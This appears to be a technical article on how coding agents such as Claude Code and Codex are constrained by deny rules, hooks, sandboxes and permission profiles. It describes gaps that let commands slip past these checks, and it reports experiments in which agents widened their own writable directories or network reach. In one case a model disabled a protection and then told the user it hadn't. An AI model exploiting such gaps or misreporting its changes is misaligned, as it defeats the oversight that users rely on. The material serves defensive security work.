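With the deny rule for hard resets, the harness refuses any call whose text matches after splitting and stripping, unless an installed extension overrides the rule. This makes a hard reset less likely, but the rule doesn't cover a script or another program that has the same effect.

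Deny rules on files have a similar gap. They cover the harness's own file tools, the shell commands it recognizes as reading or writing files, and the targets of redirects, but not a Python or Node script that opens a file itself. In the worked example, a deny rule for `Edit(/src/**)` would stop the edit tool from changing the source code, but it wouldn't stop a test that writes to the same folder.

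Patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments are especially weak. For example, a rule might allow `curl`, a program that fetches web pages, only for addresses on one site. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile because the same address can be written in many ways. It suggests denying `curl` and similar programs and allowing the separate web-fetching tool for chosen domains. That tool receives the address as a distinct argument, so the harness can compare the actual host name. The deny rules for `curl` still match only the command's text, and Anthropic recommends adding the sandbox's network limits if the restriction has to hold.

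*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 real denylists and found that 69.0–98.6% of them were fragile. The Cursor code editor replaced its denylist for automatically run commands with allowlists in 2025, according to Cursor's *Changelog*, though Cursor's *Agent Security* still describes the editor's current modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

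Deny rules are still worth having. Each takes one line and a few seconds to write, and anyone on the team can read it. Travis Media's *Claude Code Permission Modes* recommends them as everyday guardrails for much the same reasons. They also work well against mistakes. A model clearing away a failed attempt will probably write `git reset --hard` in its usual form, and a rule against that command will block it. A systematic search for gaps in the rules finds many that an agent would rarely hit by accident.

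A five-line denylist can keep a careless reset from destroying an afternoon's work, but deny rules protect much less against injected text or a model that keeps trying after a refusal. They can't make an untrusted repository safe to work on, and it would be a mistake to give an agent broader access because they are in place.

### What hooks can add

Anthropic describes a hook as a command or other check that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in its work. A PreToolUse hook runs after the model requests a tool call and before any approval prompt. It can refuse the call, force a prompt or skip the prompt.

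In one example from Anthropic, a hook blocks `rm -rf`, which deletes whole directories without asking, but allows the deletion of a single file. The harness passes the reason for the block back to the model, which can use it to choose an acceptable next step. In an Anthropic course on hooks as approval gates, an example refusal message includes which change ticket a production release needs and who has to approve it.

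A hook can also check things that a pattern can't. For example, one could refuse a hard reset only if there are uncommitted edits. Another could allow `git apply --check` while refusing other patches, if the developer removes the broad deny rule. But someone has to write and maintain these programs, and a mistake in one is harder to spot than a mistake in a one-line rule. Hooks also share the rules' main limit, since they decide before the command runs.

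A hook can refuse a call that the rules allow, but its approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule. Approval only removes prompts that don't come from an ask rule. In plan mode, where the agent explores the code and proposes changes without making them, a hook's approval has no effect on calls that write.

### Who can tighten or override the rules

Rules can come from the user's settings, the project's settings, the command line and managed settings, which an organization's administrators deploy. A deny rule from any of these overrides an allow rule from any other. A developer can therefore add restrictions but can't use an allow rule to lift the organization's deny rules. Administrators can also configure Claude Code to ignore permission rules from all other settings and switch off `bypassPermissions` mode.

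According to Anthropic's course, an engineer can use personal settings to switch off a hook stored in the project's settings, but not one stored in managed settings.

A project's settings arrive with its code, which may come from a stranger. Claude Code applies the project's allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, because these can only restrict the agent.

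The main exception to all this is a mod, a plugin with JavaScript functions that run inside Claude Code's own process. A mod can give its answer on a tool call after the hooks have run, and that answer can override a refusal. Whether it can do so depends on the setup:

- If the machine has managed settings, or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login, a call that a deny rule refuses stays refused by default. The organization can change this.
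- If neither is the case, the mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses or that a hook has blocked.

Programs often use a credential called an API key instead of a login. A session that runs on an API key doesn't count as a Team or Enterprise session, even if the user has a Team or Enterprise login stored on the machine. An automated job with an API key and no managed settings therefore has weaker deny rules than its owner may expect.

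By Anderson's standard, any mod that can override a refusal is part of the security mechanism and needs the same scrutiny as the harness. An individual developer can rely on the deny rules only as much as on the mods they have installed.

### Rules and the sandbox together

Claude Code also has a sandbox. When the user turns it on, Claude Code merges its file and web domain rules into the sandbox's configuration. For commands that run inside the sandbox, the limits also apply to scripts that open files themselves, which closes the most important gap in the file rules.

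By default, sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even if there is an ask rule for the whole `Bash` tool. Anthropic reasons that the sandbox's limits replace that general prompt. An ask rule with a pattern, such as the one for `git clean`, still triggers a prompt.

The deny rule for hard resets remains useful inside a sandbox. If the sandbox lets the agent edit source files and make commits, the agent can also run a hard reset, because that command writes to the same places. Limiting where the agent can write doesn't protect a developer's uncommitted edits from a reset, because those edits are usually in the files the agent needs to change.

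## How Codex uses the operating system to limit commands

By default, commands in Codex's sandbox can write to the project's files but not to `.git`, the directory that holds the project's Git records. This should stop a hard reset, but it should also stop commits. A command that needs more access requires approval.

Claude Code's permission rules determine whether a command may start, while Codex relies more on limiting what a command can do as it runs. The harness then doesn't have to predict from a command's text which files it will change, so it can let most commands start without asking for approval.

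### What users faced without a sandbox

Codex still had no sandbox for Windows when the engineer David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or switch on Full Access, which let Codex run everything without approval or restrictions.

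Both options are poor because the user can only decide whether a command runs without a sandbox. A user who wants the agent to run the tests but leave the rest of the disk alone cannot enforce that. With a sandbox, the user can set the limits once and let the agent run tests, builds and scripts within them.

### The workspace profile and its costs

A permission profile is a named set of limits on the files that commands can read or write and the network addresses they can contact. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles:

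- `:read-only` lets commands read files but not change them.
- `:workspace` lets commands write in the workspace, which is normally the directory where the user started Codex, and in the system's directories for temporary files.
- `:danger-full-access` removes the sandbox's limits.

Most of the reasons in the table below come from OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026. OpenAI points out the drawbacks of broad reads and of having no network. The other two drawbacks follow from the rules.

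| Default in `:workspace` | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commands can write in the workspace | Codex can edit source code without asking about every change | The agent can damage any unprotected file there, including uncommitted work |
| `.git` and `.codex` are read-only | Commands can't directly change Codex's settings or add Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set points, such as before a commit | Commits and other Git operations that write records need approval |
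| Commands can read most of the disk, within the user's own permissions | Compilers and build tools need libraries and settings from outside the project | Private files elsewhere, such as settings that contain API keys, may be readable |
| Commands have no network access | A command can't upload what it has read | The agent can't download dependencies without extra access |

The defaults for reading and network access depend on each other, because letting commands read a file of API keys is less risky when they can't send the keys anywhere. A user who turns on network access should therefore reconsider what commands can read. A profile can restrict traffic to chosen domains, but OpenAI notes that these rules don't establish whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

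Codex's order of priorities matches outside advice fairly well. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names three mandatory controls: limits on network access, no writes outside the workspace, and no writes to configuration files wherever they are. It recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't require it. Codex's defaults largely meet the first two mandatory controls, except that they allow writes to temporary directories. They probably don't fully meet the third. The `.devcontainer` directory describes a development environment that an editor can start. One of OpenAI's sample profiles has a separate line that makes this directory read-only, which suggests that the default doesn't protect it.

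Users can write their own profiles, and OpenAI recommends extending a built-in one to keep its protections. A profile written from scratch that makes the whole workspace writable may not keep `.git` read-only.

A profile can also fail to take effect because profiles don't combine with Codex's older sandbox modes (`read-only`, `workspace-write` and `danger-full-access`). If the older `sandbox_mode` setting appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, including a developer's personal settings, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the default profile. Administrators can prevent this by deploying a managed list of allowed profiles.

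### How the limits reach every process

The operating system starts each Codex command with reduced permissions. Every process that the command starts, directly or through other programs, has the same limits, as Lampson's rule for confinement requires. The sandbox therefore also covers the Node process that `npm test` starts, which Claude Code's deny rule for `node` didn't stop.

OpenAI uses a different mechanism on each operating system.

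**On macOS**, Codex writes a policy for Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the system, and has macOS start the command under it. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) gives a simplified policy for a writable workspace. This policy denies everything by default and allows reading everywhere and writing in the project. It then withdraws write access to `.git` and `.codex` and blocks the network.

**On Linux**, Codex uses bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own view of the file system. *linux sandbox*, a technical note from a mirror of Codex's code, describes how Codex builds this view in layers:

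1. The whole disk appears as read-only.
2. The workspace goes on top as a writable directory.
3. The protected directories inside the workspace go on top of that, read-only again.

In some projects, `.git` is a file that points to the real directory elsewhere, so Codex protects that directory too. Codex blocks network access with a second mechanism, seccomp, which filters the requests that a program can make to the kernel. Codex also sets a flag that stops a command from gaining extra privileges by starting another program. According to *Commit Graph*, a mirrored log of changes to the code, the Linux sandbox protects `.codex` even if the directory doesn't exist yet, so an agent needs approval to create it.

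**On Windows**, OpenAI had to build its own sandbox. Wiesen considered three existing features and rejected them all:

- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need to access. A coding agent may need a shell, Git, Python or any other program on the machine.
- Windows Sandbox opens a separate, disposable desktop. Codex has to work with the user's actual files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include the feature.
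- Integrity labels could make the workspace writable for programs that Windows trusts less. But then every such program could write there, not just Codex's commands.

OpenAI's first version created an identity that only the sandbox used and gave it write access to the workspace, except for `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. Commands still ran under the user's account, but Windows allowed a write only if both the user and at least one identity on a short list, which included the sandbox's own, had permission. This worked for files, but the first version could restrict network access only by changing settings that programs can ignore. Wiesen considered that too weak even for software that isn't malicious.

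Windows Firewall can block the network properly, but its rules couldn't single out sandboxed commands that ran under the user's account. A rule blocking Python, for example, would also have blocked the user's own Python programs. The current version therefore runs commands under one of two extra accounts that Codex creates on the machine. The firewall blocks outgoing traffic from only one of these accounts.

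The extra accounts complicate setup, which needs administrator rights. A new Windows account can't normally read another user's personal files, so the setup program has to grant it read access. OpenAI makes an exception for `~/.ssh`, where users keep login keys. *Commit Graph* attributes this to compatibility, because the OpenSSH login program reports a problem if another account can read the keys. The Windows sandbox therefore probably protects these keys better than OpenAI's general description of broad reads implies, though this protection is largely accidental.

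Codex mostly fails closed: it refuses to run a command when it can't apply the limits. OpenAI says that on macOS, Codex refuses the command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy. On Linux and Windows, Codex has weaker fallback methods and refuses policies that they don't support. The Windows fallback doesn't need administrator rights but isolates the network less well. Two developers with the same profile can therefore have different levels of protection, depending on their machines.

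### Patches, resets and interpreters in the workspace

Suppose the workspace is a Git repository and the user has kept the `:workspace` defaults. The outcomes below are inferences from the rules in OpenAI's documentation and from how Git works.

| Command | Outcome in the sandbox | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `git apply fix.patch`, for a patch to source files | Succeeds | It only writes to ordinary files in the workspace |
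| `git apply fix.patch`, for a patch to `.codex/config.toml` | Fails | The file is in a read-only directory |
| `git reset --hard` | Fails | It has to write to `.git` |
| `python3 scripts/report.py` | Runs | The sandbox limits what the script can do, not whether it starts |

A hard reset has to rewrite the index, which is a file in `.git`. Before Git changes the index, it creates a lock file next to it so that no other Git command can interfere. If `.git` is read-only, Git can't create the lock file, so it stops with an error before it touches the working files, and the developer's uncommitted edits survive. This is true even of a reset to the latest commit.

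This protection is a useful side effect, since OpenAI says it makes `.git` read-only to prevent changes to hooks. The restriction also blocks soft resets, staging, commits and new branches, because they all write to that directory. Claude Code's rules match a command's text, so they can treat a soft reset differently from a hard one, but a read-only directory blocks both. The agent can still run `git status`, `git diff` and `git log`. In practice, the agent leaves its changes uncommitted, and the developer can review them before committing them.

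Because `.git` is read-only, no command inside the sandbox can remove existing commits, so a developer who commits everything before the session can restore any tracked file afterwards. This is probably the workspace profile's most valuable guarantee for someone worried about accidents. Uncommitted edits aren't fully protected, because they are in files that the agent can overwrite. The protection also depends on where the repository is. OpenAI describes the default for a workspace whose top directory is a Git repository, so a developer who keeps several repositories in one workspace should check that each is protected.

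Applying a patch succeeds because it doesn't need to write to `.git`. The patch can also change the project's tests, which the default profile doesn't protect. A developer can protect them with a small addition:

```toml
default_permissions = "project-edit"

[permissions.project-edit]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.project-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"tests" = "read"
```

With this profile, commands can run the tests but can't change files in the `tests` directory, whether they use a patch, a redirect or a Python script. A single write path like FailureMem's is less necessary because the kernel checks every write. However, some test suites would fail because they save results or reference files next to the tests.

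An interpreter can run any program, but that program can write only to the workspace and the temporary directories, and it can't use the network. A script that saves a report in the workspace works, while one that saves it in the user's home directory fails. The harness can therefore allow Python without giving its scripts unrestricted access. Python can still delete every unprotected file in the workspace and read private files elsewhere on the disk.

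### What happens when a command needs more access

OpenAI's *Sandbox* separates the sandbox, which sets the limits, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex asks before going beyond them. Three policies are common. With `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. With `on-request`, it works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs more access, and with `never`, it doesn't ask.

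Here is how a hard reset goes under `on-request`:

1. Codex starts the command in the sandbox, and the operating system refuses the write to `.git`.
2. Git reports an error, and the working files stay as they were.
3. Codex can ask the user for permission to run the command outside the sandbox.
4. If the user approves, the reset runs without the profile's limits and discards the uncommitted edits.

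The sandbox therefore blocks the reset only until someone approves it. Under `never`, the command fails, which suits unattended work. But Full Access also uses `never`, combined with `danger-full-access`, which sets no limits. A reviewer therefore has to check both the approval and sandbox settings to know whether a configuration is strict.

Codex's second layer is a set of prefix rules, which match the beginning of a command. A rule can allow the command to run outside the sandbox, require a prompt first or forbid the command. For example, a developer could forbid the prefix `git reset --hard` so that no one can approve a hard reset in a hurry. A few test cases can check that the rule matches `git reset --hard` and `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, but not `git reset --soft HEAD~1` or `git status`.

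This is still a denylist that matches text, with the weaknesses that Chen and Lin found in such lists. But a missed match matters less in Codex than in a harness without a sandbox. If the rule doesn't match a form of the hard reset, the command still starts in the sandbox and fails when it tries to write to the read-only directory. Under `on-request`, the worst immediate result is a prompt that the developer hoped to avoid.

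Allow rules need more care because they remove the sandbox's limits. An allow rule for `npm test` is a sensible way to reduce prompts in Claude Code, but in Codex it would let tests that the agent wrote run with the user's full rights. It's also usually unnecessary, since most tests can run inside the sandbox. An allow rule for `python3` would let the agent run any Python code outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends that a person approve each action that breaks the isolation every time it runs, and considers a single approval for repeated runs inadequate. Few developers would accept this for every commit, but it's a good standard for interpreters and for anything that runs code from the project.

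*Running Codex safely* shows the managed policy OpenAI uses for its own employees, which allows only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes, so they can't choose full access. Codex can contact expected destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar domains. An automated reviewer handles approval requests.

The profile does not cover connected apps, Model Context Protocol servers or browser tools, which have their own controls. A read-only profile may keep the agent from changing local files while a connected app still lets it change records on a server. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for an app or server call if the tool is labelled as destructive, so this protection depends on the label being correct.

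### The patch tool's own check

Codex also has an editing tool, `apply_patch`, separate from the `git apply` command. The harness can check a patch's paths against the writable directories before applying it. Edits to ordinary project files can go ahead without a prompt. Under `on-request`, a patch that reaches outside the writable directories should trigger an approval request, like any other action that crosses the sandbox's boundary.

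The operating system limits where `git apply` can write. With the dedicated patch tool, the limit also depends on the harness correctly determining where a patch may write. According to ilsoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host*, OpenAI fixed a flaw in Codex CLI 0.149.0 that had allowed the patch tool to write outside the project without approval.

### Restricting reads without breaking the build

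Of Codex's defaults, cautious users are most likely to want to change broad read access. OpenAI includes a sample profile, `workspace-only`, that limits it. The profile extends `:workspace`, denies access to the whole disk, and then restores read access to a minimal set of system files that common tools need. It also removes access to the temporary directories.

How well this works depends on the project. A small Python project that uses only the system's own tools may run without changes. But many developers install compilers, language versions and package caches in their home directories, which the minimal set may not include. The build then fails, perhaps with a confusing message about a missing library. Adding the directories one by one produces an allowlist suited to the project, but it may take several failed builds.

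A less disruptive option is to keep most files readable but deny access to known secrets, such as `~/.ssh` or every file whose name ends in `.env`. This rarely breaks a build, but a denylist leaves secrets in unexpected places readable. To apply a filename pattern on Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, down to a depth the developer sets. A greater depth covers more files but can slow the start.

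Another approach is to run commands on a separate machine that doesn't contain the secrets. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that do this for the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The agent runs on the user's computer, but its commands run in a separate Linux system, which may be an emulator or a virtual machine on the same computer. That system can access only the folders the user shares with it. It has no network access by default, but if the user allows some, a proxy can add API keys to outgoing requests without revealing the keys to the agent.

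A virtual machine or container limits reads much more thoroughly than a list of denied files, because the rest of the disk isn't there to read. OpenAI decided against both for Codex because many developers have customized their laptops over time, and reproducing that setup elsewhere takes work. Some projects also need tools that run only on the host, such as Apple's tools for building iPhone apps, which don't run on Linux.

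The better choice depends on how much the user trusts the material the agent reads. Codex's default with a few denied paths seems reasonable for a familiar project with an unusual build. For a stranger's repository, where injected instructions are a real possibility, it's worth taking an hour to set up a separate system. Willison also argues for stronger isolation with smaller models, which he considers more prone to mistakes and easier to attack.

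### Harm that waits until a person runs the files

The sandbox limits Codex's commands, but it doesn't limit a file written by those commands if a person later runs it outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a program that formats source code. JavaScript projects often keep their own copy of it in `node_modules`, the folder for installed packages. This folder is in the workspace, so an agent can change the copy. If the user's editor runs that copy on every save, the changed code runs outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions.

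A review may well miss the change because Git usually ignores `node_modules`, so the altered file might not appear in `git status`. The developer could read and approve every visible change and still run the altered program on the next save.

The same delay is possible with any file that someone runs later, so OpenAI advises treating changes to scripts, build steps, package manager hooks and shared directories as sensitive. Even an ordinary test can use the network and write outside the workspace and the temporary directories when the developer runs it in a normal terminal, although it can do neither when Codex runs it.

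In response, OpenAI combines the sandbox with training the model to use its access as the user intended. That probably helps, but protection against delayed harm then depends on how the model behaves. A separate Linux system has the same problem if the user shares the whole project folder with it and then opens that folder in an editor on the host.

Developers can reduce the risk by making `node_modules` read-only in their profile. This may cause little disruption, since the default profile already prevents the agent from downloading packages, but some build tools keep caches in that folder and would fail. Developers can also delete the folder after the session and reinstall the packages, once someone has checked the agent's changes to the dependency list. Neither measure covers the tests and scripts that the agent was supposed to write, which developers can read before running or run in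 a sandbox too.

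## What happens when an agent can edit its own settings

Codex makes its settings directory, `.codex`, read-only to the commands it runs. Some harnesses instead give the agent a self-configuration tool that lets it change its own settings, including its limits.

*What May an Agent Change About Itself?* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes an incident with one of these tools. A user asked for a new file, but the agent wasn't allowed to write in the home directory. It added that directory to its own list of writable locations and created the file there. The agent could then write anywhere in the home directory, though the user had only asked for one file. The harness didn't prevent this because the tool accepted changes to any setting. Limits that an agent can edit in this way fail Anderson's test of being tamper-proof.

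The harness turns a language model into a general assistant with tools, memory, schedules and message channels, all described in one configuration file. The agent's `config_read` tool lists the settings it may change, and its `config_set` tool changes one and saves the file without asking the user to confirm. The change takes effect at the next start. Every agent gets both tools by default, even one that can't use files or a shell, because Hossain and Mahmud found that agents perform worse when they can't name a setting they are missing.

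### Three classes of setting

Refusing every change would make the tool pointless, so Hossain and Mahmud decide setting by setting, using three classes:

- **Capability** settings determine what the agent can do, such as which tools it has and what it does on a schedule.
- **Scope** settings determine where the agent can act and who can reach it, such as its writable directories.
- **Gate** settings control the checks themselves, such as the list of forbidden commands.

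The agent may change capability settings when a user asks, but it may never change scope or gate settings. Changing a gate setting removes the check on new abilities and wider reach, even though the change itself grants neither.

The rule applies even when the agent's owner asks for the change in conversation. The tool can't distinguish the owner's request from a message sent by a stranger, since both reach the agent as text. If the agent could change the list of people allowed to message it, a stranger could persuade it to add them. An owner who wants wider limits has to edit the configuration file directly.

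### A check at the point of writing

Hossain and Mahmud built the rule into `config_set` and call it a containment floor. It protects six fields:

| Field | What it controls | Class | What the check refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `writeRoots` | The directories where the agent's file tools may write | Scope | Any change |
| `allowFrom` | Who may send the agent messages | Scope | Any change |
| `server.host` | The network address of the agent's API, the interface through which other programs use it | Scope | Any change |
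| `server.tokenEnv` | The environment variable that holds the API's access token | Scope | Any change |
| `policy.deny` | The commands the agent may not run | Gate | Any change |
| `onMutate` | Whether the agent may write after reading untrusted content | Gate | Only the value that switches this protection off |

For the first five fields, the check also refuses changes that would tighten the limit. The tool can't always determine whether a replacement list or new network address is wider or narrower than the old one, so refusing every change to these fields is the safe choice.

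`config_set` also has an allowlist, and the agent can change only the fields on it. The agent can't change a new setting until a developer adds it to that list. The six-field check works as a denylist inside the allowlist, so a developer who makes a new scope setting changeable must also remember to add it to the check. Hossain and Mahmud would fix this by recording each field's class in one place and deriving both lists from that record, but they haven't built this yet.

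### Eighteen requests, with and without the check

To find out how often a model widens its own limits, Hossain and Mahmud wrote eighteen requests, six of each kind:

- Indirect requests ask for an outcome without naming a protected field, although changing one is the shortest way to get there. In one of them, the user wants to call the agent's API from a laptop on the same wifi.
- Direct requests name the change.
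- Control requests ask for legitimate capability changes, which should succeed.

Every request gives the agent permission to change its settings. In pilot runs without that permission, the model followed the instructions in the `config_set` description. It changed nothing and replied that it couldn't create files with its current tools.

The main model was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, run without reasoning. It got each request six times under every condition in the table below, except for the prompt that names both fields and effects, which was tested three times per request. Every case started with a fresh agent. A small open model, llama3.2:3b, got each request once, under fewer conditions.

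Hossain and Mahmud counted attempted changes separately from saved ones, because zero saved changes means little if the model never tried to make any. They had seen this in another safety test of the same harness, which used six web pages containing hostile instructions. In three runs, the agent carried out none of the instructions, but it also never requested a write, so the gate had nothing to block.

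The table gives the results for gpt-5.6-luna. Where the check was absent, every attempt ended in a saved change.

| Defence | Protected changes saved, indirect requests | Protected changes saved, direct requests | Legitimate changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 21 of 36 |
| Prompt that names the fields | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Prompt that names the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
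| Prompt that names both | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Check, with tool descriptions that don't mention it | 0 of 36 (3 attempts) | 0 of 36 (23 attempts) | 22 of 35 |
| Check, with the harness's normal descriptions | 0 of 35 (no attempts) | 0 of 36 (25 attempts) | 20 of 32 |

With no defence, gpt-5.6-luna saved a protected change in 25 of 72 cases (35%), and llama3.2:3b did so in 7 of 12. With the check, the two models together attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. The zero follows from the code, since a refused change never reaches the file. The number of attempts is more informative because it shows that the check had protected changes to block.

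In 17 of the 25 cases that make up the 35%, the user had named the change. This makes the figure less alarming, since a change the owner asked for is little cause for concern. Hossain and Mahmud still count these cases because the tool can't identify the sender.

The eight saved changes after indirect requests are closer to the original incident. Five came from the wifi request, where the model moved the API from an address only the same computer could use to one other machines could reach. The incident itself didn't recur. A request for a file in the home directory led to no saved change in 24 passes. Hossain and Mahmud call the behaviour compliance rather than initiative, which seems right because every request had granted permission.

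### Why a written prohibition wasn't enough

Telling the model which settings to leave alone would be simpler, but each of the two single prompts in the table stopped only one kind of request. The prompt that named the six fields stopped every direct request, because those requests used the same names, but it didn't reduce changes to protected settings after indirect requests. The prompt that described forbidden effects, such as wider network access, stopped every indirect request but left direct ones about as successful as before. A developer who tested either prompt only with requests that used similar wording would have seen no failures.

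With a prompt that named both the fields and the effects, GPT-5.6-luna saved a protected change in 4 of 36 cases, compared with 12 of 36 without a prompt in the same run. In one of the four, it switched off the protection against writes after untrusted content and then told the user that it couldn't. Anyone who relies on a prompt should check the settings file itself, since the model's account of what it changed may be wrong. With llama3.2:3b, the prompt that named the fields made no visible difference. The model saved a protected change in 8 of 11 cases with the prompt and 7 of 12 without it.

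Many developers write prohibitions of this kind in a project's instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code gives to the model as text. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how people control agents, notes that such rules are easy to write but depend on the model to follow them. Hossain and Mahmud recommend that developers who can change only the prompt name both the fields and the effects, and treat the prohibition as a way to reduce risk.

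### How far the results can be trusted

The 36 cases in most cells are six requests repeated six times. A model tends to respond to the same request in the same way, so Hossain and Mahmud put the effective sample size closer to 6 than to 36. Under the prompt that named the fields, one request, about a program that stores credentials, produced 6 of the 10 saved changes. Without that request, 4 of 30 cases would have produced a saved change. The exact rates are therefore uncertain. The reversal between the two prompts is more reliable because it is large and appeared in both runs.

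Another limitation is that Hossain and Mahmud tested only two models, neither in a reasoning mode. A model that reasons before it acts might notice that a change widens its limits, or it might find more ways to satisfy the request, and the experiment can't show which.

Technical failures are a smaller concern. Hossain and Mahmud excluded the nine turns that ended in an error before the model made any tool call, but counting them wouldn't change the main results.

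Legitimate changes succeeded about as often with the check as without it, but this is weak evidence that the check has no drawbacks. One of the six control requests failed in all 24 passes because the model kept looking for a scheduling tool instead of changing the schedule setting. The controls also include only changes that the check permits, so they can't measure its main drawback, which is that an owner has to edit a file by hand to change a protected setting.

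For coding agents, the check's most serious limit is that it covers only changes made through `config_set`. An agent with a shell can edit the configuration file directly. Under Hossain and Mahmud's rule, an ability that gives the agent another way to change a protected setting should count as scope, but their harness treats the shell as a capability, so the agent may enable it. This was the only way around the check that they found in their search. In response to one of their requests, gpt-5.6-luna did enable the shell. They suggest applying the same rule when the harness loads the file, but haven't built this.

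An assistant that handles messages can often do without a shell, but a coding agent usually needs one. With a shell available, the check on the self-configuration tool no longer guarantees anything about the settings, because the agent could change them through the shell instead. The check still helps when the model would have used the tool because it was the easiest way to do what the user asked.

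### Three ways to protect the settings

**Removing the self-configuration tool** is the simplest remedy. OpenClaw, a harness for persistent personal agents, has separate tool allowlists and denylists for each agent, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. With such lists, a developer can withhold the tool from an agent that reads strangers' messages and keep it for one that doesn't.

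A smaller experiment by Hossain and Mahmud gives some support to removal. Their harness can start an agent in a phase with five reading tools, plus a tool for switching to a phase with more. On 24 tasks where the right first step was to read something or do nothing, gpt-5.6-luna scored 91.7% with the switching tool and 100% without it. Leaving the extra tools out of the switching tool's description made no difference. But gpt-5.6-luna made only four errors in 48 cases across the two descriptions, and llama3.2:3b did slightly worse without the switching tool, scoring 66.7% against 70.8% with it.

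If a developer removes the tools, the user has to make even harmless changes by hand. The developer could remove only `config_set` and keep `config_read`. The agent could then still name the setting it needs, which was the original reason for having the tools, and the user could decide whether to change it.

**Having the tool refuse changes to protected fields** keeps the convenience of letting the agent turn on a tool or change a schedule. The tool can also give a reason when it refuses. In the wifi example, the model told the user that it had enabled the API but couldn't make it reachable from other machines, so the user knew what was left to do. This suits agents that have no shell and no other way to write to the settings file. It requires someone to classify every setting correctly and keep the list of protected fields up to date.

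**Keeping the settings where the agent can't write** is the only one of the three that also protects them from shell commands. A patch or an interpreter can change any writable settings file in the workspace. A hard reset can also loosen a rule by accident if Git tracks the file and the developer tightened the rule without committing the change. If the operating system makes the file read-only to the agent's processes, none of these commands can change it.

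NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, says an agent should not be able to change its configuration files, even with the user's approval. Only the user should change them, by editing them directly. This is stricter than Codex, where a user can approve a command to run outside the sandbox. It matches Hossain and Mahmud's rule for protected fields, although NVIDIA applies it to whole files.

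NVIDIA also counts hooks, the startup commands of Model Context Protocol servers, and instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` as configuration, along with the settings that contain the command allowlists and denylists. Hooks and startup commands often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can use them to run code without the sandbox's limits. A malicious hook committed to a shared repository can affect everyone who clones the project. If instruction files are protected, developers who like the agent to keep its own notes there would have to copy the changes in by hand.

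Keeping the settings outside the environment where commands run protects them better than making the file read-only. OpenClaw's documentation describes a trusted Gateway that is separate from untrusted execution, which can happen on a different machine. If the settings stay on the trusted side, a command on the untrusted side has no settings file to overwrite. As of August 2026, OpenClaw's sandboxing is off by default, so installing OpenClaw doesn't by itself provide this protection. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* says that OpenAI manages its own persistent agents through trusted control-plane services, combined with Codex's sandbox and automatic review. Some build pipelines keep settings out of an agent's reach by reading them only after a person has merged them.

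For a coding agent, the third remedy should come first. The other two are worth adding because they prevent the most likely accident with little effort, but neither is enough while the agent has shell access.

None of the three covers an agent that gains new abilities without changing its settings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that installs a package and can then do anything the package can do. The permission a person gave at the start no longer matches what the agent can do. If injected text caused the installation, the agent keeps the added abilities for the rest of the session.

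The same work proposes tying the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its configuration, including its instructions, model, tools and memory. Any change would invalidate the credentials until someone authorized the agent again. This would catch changes that the other controls miss, but only after they had happened. Reauthorizing the agent could also become tiresome, since its memory changes all the time and most changes are harmless. The system would need a way to tell which ones matter.

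### When rewriting itself is the agent's job

Some research systems are supposed to change themselves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent that had a shell and an editing tool, and let it rewrite its own code. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test on coding tasks. Each round has four steps:

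1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, up from 20.0% for the first agent. It could edit files in smaller pieces, and it attempted a task several times and chose the best attempt. These are changes to capabilities under Hossain and Mahmud's classification.

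The agents didn't control their own scope. They ran in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access, and they couldn't change the host machine. Their underlying language models stayed the same. The agents also couldn't edit the outer process that chose which versions to develop and which to keep. Zhang and colleagues attribute that last restriction to a limited computing budget rather than safety, and suggest lifting it in future work.

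Later systems go further. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs a separate test on a change before using it further. An agent that changes its tools in the middle of a task leaves much less room for such a test, so more depends on the sandbox around it.

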